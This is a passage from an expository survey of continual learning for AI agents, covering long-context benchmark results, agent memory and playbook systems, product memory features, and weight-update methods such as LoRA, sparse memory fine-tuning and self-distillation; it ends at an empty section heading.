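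Models do less well on harder searches. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged each model's scores across lengths, giving more weight to the wider intervals at the long end, and compared the average up to 128,000 tokens with the average up to a million. The overall score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost 60.5%. If a text was too long for a model's window, the testers cut out the middle, so some of the largest losses probably reflect a small window more than poor use of a large one.

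The losses varied widely by ability. On a retrieval test with eight similar targets in the text, GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85 to 50. But when the task was to handle a new case in the same way as many worked examples in the context, both still scored about 98 over the full range. This is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that a model learns from examples in its context.

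Task difficulty matters as well as context length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did quite well on the easier tasks at 128,000 tokens and above, but all of them scored much lower as the tasks got harder.

The position of evidence in the context also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three became less accurate as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They made least use of evidence near the middle, which would be the third and fourth months in a six-month record of a job.

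This result counts against Amodei's explanation. DeepSeek built V4-Pro to handle a million tokens, so a gap between training length and serving length can hardly explain a decline that begins below 16,000. Training on longer contexts also has limits. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that longer windows in pretraining helped up to a point and then made models worse, both at predicting text and at answering questions from memory. As a rough rule, gains level off or reverse once the training window is ten to a hundred times as long as the average text in the evaluation. By that rule, a training window of 15 million tokens would make sense only for work that typically runs to at least 150,000 tokens. A long job might reach that length, but developers would have to find or generate a lot of material that long.

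### Learning a pattern from many episodes

Finding a fact is a small part of learning a job. An editor who has watched Patel accept and reject hundreds of cuts has to predict what he would think of a new one, and no single episode contains the answer. Yen and colleagues call this pattern learning and distinguish it from recall and from state tracking, or working out how things stand after a long series of changes.

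In one of their pattern-learning tests, the model reads a chess player's recent games and predicts the player's next move in a position new to the player. In another, it sees how a simulated conference official ranked sets of papers and has to rank new papers the same way. The official has hidden preferences among qualities such as novelty and soundness. Both tasks are fairly close to learning what a particular boss wants.

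More examples should make these tasks easier. The table shows how five commercial models scored. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which a model scored above (positive) or below (negative) the mean, averaged over six datasets. Each dataset's mean and standard deviation cover all 30 models and six lengths.

| Model | Pattern learning, 8K tokens | 64K | 128K | State tracking, 8K | 128K |
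|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 2.04 | 0.52 |

Four of the five models did worse at pattern learning when given 16 times as much material to learn from, and only GPT-5.6 Terra improved. At 512,000 tokens, many of the commercial models barely beat simple guessing rules on these tasks, especially in forecasting.

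The failures seem to come partly from models settling on a pattern too early. In a test on market data, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B identified two examples where the answer was the last number in the row. It applied that rule without using the other examples and got the answer wrong. Giving models more room to reason helped up to a point, then stopped helping.

These scores are an imperfect measure of learning on the job. As the input grows, the ranking test also gives the model more papers to rank, which makes it harder, and market prices may contain very little pattern to find. All five models date from around the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The steep fall in state tracking is also less serious than it looks, because the testers told models not to use code. An agent at work can check a file's current contents or write a program to keep count, but it has no file that records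 Patel's taste.

In the test by Huang and colleagues, near-perfect scores with worked examples seem to suggest the opposite. Yen and colleagues argue that earlier tests of this kind mostly involve sorting items into categories and learning the right answer format. In their own tests, each case has its own hidden pattern, which the model cannot have seen in training. Together, the two results suggest that long contexts already work well for learning procedures that examples make clear, but much less well for learning someone's judgement. Tests in which an agent keeps its full history through a series of jobs come closer to settling the question.

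### A memory of fixed size

Some researchers think the cache is the wrong kind of memory for continual learning. In *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) agree with Amodei that in-context learning is a practical route to continual learning, but they argue that standard attention cannot fully achieve it.

Attention can be treated as a small learning problem. Each key and its value form a training example, and the query is a new case whose value the model has to predict. Standard attention predicts it by averaging the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys resemble the query. Statisticians call this kind of method nonparametric because it keeps every example rather than fitting a rule to them. The memory it needs therefore grows for as long as the agent runs, and must eventually exceed what fixed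 hardware can hold.

Discarding the less important entries to save storage can lose information the model needs later. For example, a model might receive four instructions in order: set x to 5, set y to x + 5, set x to 3, set z to y + x. The correct value of z is 13, but a model that has dropped the third instruction gets 15, however well it remembers the others. Methods that keep every entry and read only the best matches, as DeepSeek's do, avoid that loss, but their storage still grows.

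McDermott and colleagues propose replacing the cache with a small network of fixed size that learns as the text comes in. Call its adjustable numbers φ, to keep them apart from the model's ordinary weights θ. After each token,

φ_t = φ_(t−1) − β ∇L(φ_(t−1); k_t, v_t)

where L measures how badly the memory predicts the value v_t from the key k_t, ∇L is the direction in which changing φ would raise that error fastest, and β sets the size of the step. The memory takes up the same space after a billion tokens as after a thousand. It also has to merge experiences, because it has no room to keep them apart. This is a form of test-time training, and it blurs the line between context and weights, since some numbers inside the model now change with use.

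The paper describes several weaknesses in these methods. The simplest version stores its associations in a single matrix. A 128-by-128 matrix can keep at most 128 fully distinct pairs apart, and new entries can overwrite old ones, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. Deeper networks hold more but take a lot of computation to update. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models of up to about 8 billion weights. It is also unclear what the memory should be optimized for, because perfect recall of old pairs would not make it good at new cases.

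The hardware argument is less pressing for office work than it sounds. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, a billion tokens would take up 890 gigabytes, and an office worker producing Nesov's 30,000 tokens a day would need 91 years to reach that total. But at 1,000 tokens per second of video, an agent that watches for eight hours a day would reach it in about 35 days.

The claim that a memory should merge experiences into general knowledge is more relevant to Patel's objection, because longer contexts help current models least with pattern learning. So far there is little sign that fixed-size memories do better. Some models already use them in some of their layers, including Kimi Linear, which Yen and colleagues tested. The pattern-learning score of its instruction-tuned version fell from 0.41 at 8,000 tokens to −0.31 at 128,000. Over the same range, Gemma 4 31B, which has no such memory,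 went from 0.42 to 0.40. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the idea.

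## Whether written notes and stored skills can replace learning

Another reply is that an agent can write down what it learns before each session ends. Its supporters think good notes, saved examples and small programs could give the agent most of what an employee learns on the job, without changing its weights.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's first essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, but he thought Patel's examples mostly showed how little work anyone had put into the tools. He suggested giving the model a collection of Patel's rewritten paragraphs at the start of every session, and recording the reason for an optimisation in a code comment. He didn't know whether such comments worked yet, but the model would read them whenever it opened that code, without having to search for them.

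Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing very unequal investments. Senior people spend a great deal of time on a new worker, and in many jobs it takes years before she brings in more than she costs. Hardly anyone had put that much into a single agent, and it made little sense to while models were improving so quickly. He thought a narrow agent could achieve a lot if its owner made that kind of effort, training it on the common parts of the job, building tools for it and having it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor. He expected memory and light fine-tuning to handle preferences like Patel's, though not to change a model's abilities radically.

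In this version of the reply, a person does much of the learning. Patel would have to notice what the model gets wrong, choose the examples and write the comments, whereas his human editors do the equivalent themselves. The reply is stronger if the model can do this work itself.

### Prosaic continual learning

*When Memories Get Good* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes that stronger case. It calls the approach "prosaic" continual learning because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. At the end of each task, the model writes short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and longer documentation, which it can search when needed. A memory might record that the company prefers German, or where to find the documentation.

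The essay estimates how long the space would last. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, then

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens of notes a day instead of 10,000, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a newer model, which can read the old notes and shorten them. Text has this advantage over the key-value cache, and over fine-tuning, which a company would have to repeat for each new model.

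These numbers are illustrative and measure only how much space the notes take up. A model may still make poor use of half a million tokens of notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends keeping a Claude Code instruction file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably.

The essay also explains why model-written notes have often been poor. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned during the session, which a fresh copy of itself would lack, from what was already in its weights. It then has to predict how the fresh copy will respond to the note. The author expects models to improve at this, especially if developers train them for it. The author concedes that notes supply information without making the model more intelligent, and that in this scheme intelligence increases only when the developer releases a new model.

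### From summaries to playbooks

Agent developers have tried many kinds of memory since 2023. The main designs differ in what they store and how they return it to the context.

| Design | What it keeps | Who writes it, and when | How it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the session so far | Usually the model, when the window is filling up | The harness puts it in place of the full history |
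| Notepad | Plans, findings and reminders | The model, at any point in the task | The model opens the file again |
| Reflexion (2023) | An analysis of what went wrong | The model, after a failed attempt | The harness adds it to the next attempt at the same task |
| Voyager (2023) | A working program with a description | The model, once the program has succeeded | The harness finds programs whose descriptions fit the new task |
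| Mem0 | Short facts from conversations | A model, as the conversation goes on | A search finds facts similar to the current request |
| ACE (2025) | A long list of lessons, called a playbook | The model, after one or more tasks | The harness includes the whole list every time |

Reflexion showed that a model could improve by criticising its own failure in words. But as Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) note in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, an agent that works this way starts from scratch on each new task, and often it can't try the same task again.

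Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, carried skills from one task to the next by storing them as code. Its model wrote a program for a small goal, such as making a tool, then ran it in the game and revised it until it worked. Later programs could call the stored ones, so the agent built complicated skills from simple ones. A stored program also keeps every detail of a procedure, unlike a summary. The method depends on the game showing whether the program worked, and much office work provides no such feedback.

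Mem0 addresses the simpler problem of an agent that forgets basic facts between sessions, such as which database the company uses. In its original design, a model picks out facts worth keeping, compares them with similar stored facts, and adds, changes or deletes entries. The company that sells the system, also called Mem0, emphasizes that users can keep the same memory across machines and coding agents. This kind of memory helps an agent more with facts about a workplace than with how to do the work.

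ACE aims at the second kind of knowledge. It grew out of Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model keeps a sheet of strategies and rewrites all of it at each update. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these full rewrites can lower performance, using AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the sheet was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the sheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without a sheet.

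In ACE, the model first attempts a task. In a second call, it reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, and in a third, it turns them into short separate entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model ever rewrites the whole playbook. Each entry carries a count of how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful.

Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. Without a playbook, it averaged 42.4 on AppWorld's four scores. After up to five passes through a set of training tasks, it averaged 59.4 on new test tasks. It still reached 57.2 when the lesson-writing call had no correct answers to use, only signs such as whether the code ran. When the agent started with an empty playbook and learned during the test, it reached 56.1, compared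 with 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. These gains are on new tasks, so they are better evidence of learning than gains from repeating old ones.

The results were worse when the agent had no good way to tell whether it had succeeded. In one test, the model had to label items in financial documents with one of 139 categories. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it was given the correct label after each answer, but fell to 67.3% when it wasn't. A wrong label is harder to notice than code that doesn't run, because it doesn't produce an error.

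### Which notes help

ACE's own model decides which lessons are helpful. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked those decisions against results. They ran ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three open-weight models on an online shopping test, a text game about household chores, and AppWorld.

Some playbooks helped a lot. One raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the household game from 74.9 to 97.5, but another lowered the same model's AppWorld score by 69.6 points. Even with the same model, tasks and procedure, scores were 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three playbooks that differed only because of chance and the order of the practice tasks. The score with no playbook was 78.4. Keeping only the lessons the model had marked as most helpful didn't solve the problem. Across 81 groups of lessons, those marks had a rank correlation of just 0.21 with the lessons' measured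 effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Pham and colleagues measure the effect with a randomised experiment, much like a drug trial. They sort a playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic. For every practice task they toss a coin for each block to decide whether the agent sees it. The effect of a block is then

average success with the block − average success without it

They keep the blocks with a positive effect, up to 40% of the playbook's length. They do this for three playbooks, then test the three shortened versions, the three originals and no playbook on new practice tasks, and use whichever does best.

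| What the agent gets | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons the system itself rates highest | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| The full method | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from growing several playbooks and testing them. Removing the bad blocks adds only half a point overall, but about three points when ACE playbooks have grown through up to ten rounds of practice.

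In these tests, models did worse on average with ACE's whole playbook than with no playbook, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found. Differences between the models may explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights, while the three models here have between 9 and 31 billion and may write worse lessons. Newer models may also have less to gain. Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 on AppWorld without a playbook, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had needed one to reach 76.2 on the ordinary test tasks a year earlier. The two set-ups may differ somewhat, but using a newer model seems to have improved the score about as much as adding a playbook did for the older one.

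The experiment also requires many tasks. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the standard error of a block's measured effect after n tasks is at most about 1/√n. Getting it down to five percentage points can therefore take 400 tasks, and even then the effect of a single lesson is usually too small to measure. A company with one agent preparing its monthly accounts will never have that many tasks. A company with hundreds of agents doing similar work could randomise notes among them, but only if it can tell good work from bad, so Patel's point about skills that nobody can score applies here too.

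### Memory in current products

The leading products mostly let a model write the notes and have a second process tidy them. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Code keeps an index of its own notes and loads up to the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every session. Detailed notes go into separate topic files, which the model opens as needed.

Codex does less by default because its memory feature is off until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once it is on, a background process waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns useful parts of it into files on the user's machine. OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in an instruction file or the project's documentation.

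ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of facts, saved mainly when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that replaced this in June 2026, in which a background process reads past conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. In OpenAI's own tests, as The Decoder reports, ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% with the new system, and its success rate at following the user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. This is fast progress, but the new system still fails to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time, which would be annoying in an assistant at work.

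Anthropic gives the same name to a similar process for agents that companies build on its platform. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads an existing set of notes and the records of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new set that merges duplicates, replaces entries that later events contradicted and adds patterns it has noticed. The process leaves the old set unchanged, so a person can compare the two and reject the new one. Because the sessions can come from different agents, all of them can use a lesson from one agent's mistake, which is hard to arrange among human employees. Unlike the "dreaming" that Patel described, this process doesn't change any weights.

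### A style correction becomes a note

Suppose a charity's agent drafts a letter to donors that begins "We are thrilled to announce". The director replaces that opening with a plain statement of the news and adds, "Just tell them what happened. They've had a year of bad news from us." The agent now has to decide what to write in its notes.

An agent might write the note "Avoid enthusiastic language", which is so general that its next job advertisement would be dull and its thank-you letter to a volunteer would be cold. Pham and colleagues found a real case in a playbook for AppWorld, where an agent ends each task by submitting a result. One lesson was to always submit a definite answer, but many of the tasks expect no answer. With this and similar rules in its context, the agent wrongly gave an answer in 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model had marked the lesson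 helpful 123 times and never marked it harmful. When the model could see which checks had failed, it wrote no such rule.

The agent might instead write "Do not use the phrase 'We are thrilled to announce'". That note is too narrow, because the next letter could still begin "We are delighted to share".

The note "Write plainly to donors" is about right until the charity has a good year and its letters still sound apologetic. The note leaves out the director's reason, so the agent can't tell when that reason no longer applies. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which ChatGPT could keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Its new system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore" after the trip. In OpenAI's tests, the share of time-dependent questions that ChatGPT handled correctly rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. But an agent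 can use a calendar to tell when a trip has ended, and it has no equally simple way to tell when donors' mood has improved.

A good note can also come up at the wrong time. A search may turn up a note about donor letters while the agent is writing a speech for the donors' summer party, because both mention donors. Or the search may miss the note when the next letter calls them "supporters". *When Memories Get Good* finds that the model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up notes from the start of its context in conversations where they aren't relevant, while Claude ignores them. Claude Code lets users attach a rule to particular files, so that the rule loads only when the model reads one of them. That would work here if all the donor letters are in one folder.

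A better note might read: "Letters to donors, spring 2026: give the news plainly, because a year of bad news has made them wary. Ask the director again once things improve." The agent could save both versions of the opening with it. This short note deals with most of the problems above, but it is hard to derive from the director's remark. The agent has to see that her second sentence matters more than her first and limits where the advice applies.

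### Training a model to write better lessons

Developers can train models to write and use notes better. *When Memories Get Good* sketches one method, which its author had not tried. A model finishes a task and writes notes, then a fresh copy attempts other tasks with those notes in its context. The first model is rewarded for how well the copy does, with a penalty for longer notes. Most of the new tasks would be similar to the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, so that models also learn when to ignore a note.

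Shalev and colleagues have tested something close to it. They use two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, attempts three or five tasks of the same type. The other, the reflector, reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions for future tasks. The actor then gets new tasks, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. Training changes only the reflector's weights. The reflector proposes eight sets of instructions, the actor replays the same few tasks under each, and reinforcement learning makes the reflector more likely to write the kinds of instructions that were more successful.

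To keep the reflector from doing well by memorising good instructions for the types of task in its training, Shalev and colleagues tested it on other types. In the household game, it trained on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere, then wrote instructions for tasks that involve cooling an object or finding two of them. With three tasks per round, the actor succeeded at 13.3% of cooling tasks with the original instructions, 42.4% with instructions from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with instructions from the trained one. For finding two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. Across this game and a second one, and both round sizes, the trained reflector did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

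So learning from experience is partly a skill that training can improve, and the skill carries over to new types of task, though less reliably between games. One reflector trained on the second game, played on a small grid, beat the untrained model on four of the six types of household task, while another did worse on all six.

The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because at the end of each run the researchers tested up to ten sets of instructions on a fixed set of tasks and reported the best set's score on those same tasks. They acknowledge that a real workplace may have no such fixed set of tasks. Some of the lessons the reflector generated were very simple, such as that an actor trying to cool a potato should look for a fridge. A larger model would not need that lesson, so part of the gain probably came from prompting a weak model to use information already in its weights.

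Other groups have started training models directly for memory. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to keep notes in ordinary files. Its average success rate was higher than that of memory systems without training and models trained to compact their own context. However, its notes lasted for only one task, so this is closer to taking good notes than to learning a job. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes training a model to write notes that last longer. The model first learns the correct format from a larger model, then learns through reinforcement learning which notes prove useful later.

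In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a model reads the record of one success or failure and writes notes to help an agent with new tasks of the same type. It may write nothing, which is sensible because a bad lesson can do a lot of damage.

### The saxophone again

In Patel's analogy, a saxophone teacher can only pass written instructions from one pupil to the next. Mowshowitz doubted that the comparison was fair even to written instructions, because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of them, along with programs to run, and can split the work among several copies. Unlike a music teacher, the user can also send in "the exact same student in the same mental state" as often as necessary. He was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

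Somebody would still have to listen to the robot and adjust the program, as the child listens and adjusts, but only once, because the program keeps the result. The same is true of any part of a job that should come out the same way every time, such as laying out a transcript. Code is also the safest place for a rule that must always be followed. Claude Code can run a check at a fixed point in the work, whatever the model does, so the software team that wants no customer names in its error messages could have a program look for them.

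Text is enough for local facts and for the reasons behind decisions. For example, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey's agents use a feature called dreaming to remember details such as workarounds for certain file types, and their completion rate rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could mean that a very poor agent became a mediocre one. Still, when an agent fails because it can't open a file, a one-line note is enough to fix the problem.

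Taste is harder to describe, but an agent can store examples of it, such as Patel's rewritten paragraphs. The biologist who recognises macrophages could label a few hundred images without explaining what she looks for. An agent could compare each new image with the most similar labelled ones, or use her labels to train a small image classifier and call it as a tool. Training the classifier would update its weights but not the agent's, and it would make a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides much cheaper than Patel assumed.

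Examples work less well when a judgement depends on a lot of context. A video editor's choice of where to cut may depend on the whole interview, earlier episodes and what the audience has grown tired of. A folder of good and bad cuts leaves most of that out, and adding the rest would make the input so long that current models would get worse at finding the pattern. The editor also notices when a cut feels slow as he makes it, long before anyone comments. An agent can save only the lessons it notices, so to learn this way it would first have to judge its own cuts about as well as he does.

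## Whether agents should update their weights while deployed

Notes, programs and saved examples leave the model itself unchanged. Some researchers agree with Patel that this holds agents back, and think the remedy is to stop freezing the weights. An agent would then learn from its work the same way it learned everything else. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought this closer than people commonly assume. The main difficulty is teaching a model something new without damaging what it already knows.

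### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or any simulator an agent could train in. On this view, an agent can only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that people once had no need for the term "continual learning" because everyone thought of learning as continual.

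Sutton and Javed go further than Patel, who argues that training pipelines for small, local skills wouldn't be worth the money. If they are right, even free pipelines would not be enough, because no set of practice tasks could cover everything an agent will meet. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

The hypothesis does not specify which part of an agent has to change. A folder of notes is also an approximation of the world, and an agent can update it every day. The case for changing the weights also depends on the claim that text can't hold enough of what the agent needs.

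Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed. It keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units to random values, so that some units are always ready to learn. This addresses loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training, but it is less clear how it would protect old knowledge. Oak Lab has not yet reached its target of a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

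### Copying a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for changing the weights in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random weights. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the program's next move from a million steps of this learning, then freeze the transformer's weights. He asks whether this frozen copy would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original would.

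Byrnes doesn't believe that a practical transformer with fixed weights can imitate a system that keeps learning. The original system improves because a learning rule changes its weights millions of times. The copy would have to simulate that whole process in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by discovering the learning rule and running it.

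He is partly answering Amodei's suggestion that longer contexts may be enough. In his view, "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5". He proposes a test, which nobody has run, in which a developer removes everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. The model must understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, and it has only a fixed number of layers to work through such dependencies for each token it produces. He thinks the model's own notes would not help, because it has to read them with the same unchanged weights.

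An obvious reply is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. One commenter on the post argued that RL can reward a model for learning within its context window. The model might learn to write explanations that suit its early layers, notice when one hasn't worked, and try another. Each token it writes carries the result of its last layer back to the first, so a long chain of reasoning can take far more steps than the model has layers. The commenter granted that current models are bad at this and that RL is an inefficient way to teach it. But automating AI research may not require anything as hard as reinventing linear algebra, since models already know most of the relevant fields. The reply is stronger if Ryan Greenblatt is right that people learn at work in much the same way as models do in RL.

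Byrnes says his post takes no position on whether today's leading models work mainly by imitation, so it doesn't show that a model trained with RL can't learn while deployed. He does propose a fair test for anyone who claims that a frozen network has learned how to learn, which is to train the copy on data that ends before the teacher has mastered the game and see whether the copy overtakes the teacher. One commenter offered a published example, then conceded that he had misread its graph. Another built a small network that copied a rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The network had practised for 50 steps at a time and went on learning up to the 100th, though the rule it copied was very simple.

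Byrnes also expects that language models will not be able to invent useful concepts and then train them into their own weights. This limitation would matter less for most jobs than for science, because an agent can learn things like when Patel will find a cut too slow without inventing new concepts.

### How two kinds of letter can share a weight

Training new lessons into the weights causes catastrophic forgetting when old and new tasks depend on the same weights. Suppose a charity has a tiny model that decides how formal a letter should be, with two weights, a and b:

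formality = a + b × (1 if the letter goes to a donor, otherwise 0)

The model scores a letter to a donor by adding two weights, a and b, and the score should be 2. Both weights start at zero and contribute equally to the error, so training raises each to 1. The charity then trains the model on letters to suppliers, which should score 3. Only a affects those scores, so training raises a to 3 while b stays at 1. The model now scores supplier letters correctly, but it gives donor letters 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

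The model can learn both lessons. With a = 3 and b = −1, supplier letters score 3 and donor letters score 2, and training on both kinds together would find these values. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* likewise notes that real networks that forget when trained on two tasks in turn can typically do well on both when trained on them jointly.

Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It works, but the set of old examples grows with experience, and a modern language model has already gone through many rounds of training that would all need replaying. A customer usually can't do this because the developer doesn't share its training data.

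Another remedy is to give supplier letters a weight c of their own and train only c. With a and b held at 1, c rises to 2. Supplier letters then score 1 + 2 = 3, and donor letters still score 2. In a large model, the hard part is finding weights that can encode the new lesson without affecting the old lessons.

### Changing fewer weights

The most common way to limit a change is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

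W′ = W + BA

If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 2,048 by 32 and A is 32 by 2,048, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, about 3% as many. A company can store these 131,072 numbers in a separate file and remove them to get the original model back. LoRA limits how complicated the change can be, but while the numbers are attached, they affect nearly everything the model does, not just one task.

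Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to do that. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million slots replaces part of one layer. For each token, the model makes four parallel lookups, each of which reads the 32 slots that match best. When a new fact arrives, the method counts which slots the model uses for it and gives each slot i a score:

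score(i) = (slot i's share of all lookups) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of batches sampled from ordinary web text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that also use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm and the score are both zero, however much the new fact depends on that slot. If nine do, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

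Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using many paraphrases of each. Its score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, with which the model learned at least as many of the new facts. The choice of slots mattered a great deal, because training every slot that a fact touched still caused severe forgetting. Some of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

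Lin and colleagues used a model built with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after their main training, and again finds that they learn quickly and forget little. In its tests, full fine-tuning taught the model less and made it much worse at solving maths problems.

In both studies, the models mostly learn facts, which an agent could keep just as well in a file. The studies show that a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, but they don't show that it can learn an editor's taste this way.

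### A model as its own teacher

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce text from another source. Much of that text is unlike what the model would have written, so training has to change its weights a lot. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by having the model teach itself from an example.

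Take the charity director who rewrote the agent's letter to donors. The "student" is the model with only the request for a letter in its context. The "teacher" is the same model with the request and the director's version. The student writes a draft. At every token of that draft, training compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to each possible next token, and moves the student's towards the teacher's. If x is the request and c is the example, training reduces

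L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. (In practice the method worked better with the two swapped.) At the end, the model should write without the example roughly as it used to write with it.

This method closely resembles the one Patel sketched for the end of 2027, which would store a week's lessons in the weights. It also counts against his premise 4, because it needs no purpose-built environment or score, though it does need someone to provide a good example.

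Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the teacher is good enough. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and every time when given a correct example for the same request. The example contained the answer, but the model's reasoning was also sound in the 50 cases they inspected. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, at a distance of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills as the model learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on another began.

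*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model of reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning rewrites the model's choice at every step along the teacher's path, so it can learn a single task almost perfectly but overwrites choices that earlier tasks need. Self-distillation changes less, but it also keeps some of the original model's mistakes. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that the basic self-distillation method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete answer, which favours new learning as much as possible. Its refinement lets the developer set how strongly the example counts.

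*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related method to RL and reports a better balance than GRPO, a widely used RL method, between learning to program and keeping other abilities. Training on a saved set of the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and caused more forgetting. So the model seems to benefit from practising on its own current output.

Self-distillation also inherits a weakness of in-context learning, which is that the model can draw the wrong rule from what it is shown. If it takes the director's letter to mean that all letters should be gloomy, training will make it write gloomy letters even when it isn't shown one. In Yen and colleagues' work on pattern learning, even good models often drew the wrong rule from many examples. Training such a rule into the weights would make it harder to remove.

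In SEAL, a method MIT researchers introduced in 2025, a model writes its own training material. It reads a passage, writes out implications or questions and answers, and is trained on them with a small LoRA update. The updated model is then tested, and the result serves as the reward, so RL favours the kinds of material that teach well. This is similar to training models to write better lessons for a prompt, except that the lessons go into the weights. The basic method does not protect older lessons, and the researchers found that the model got worse on earlier passages as updates accumulated.

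### New skills and changed facts

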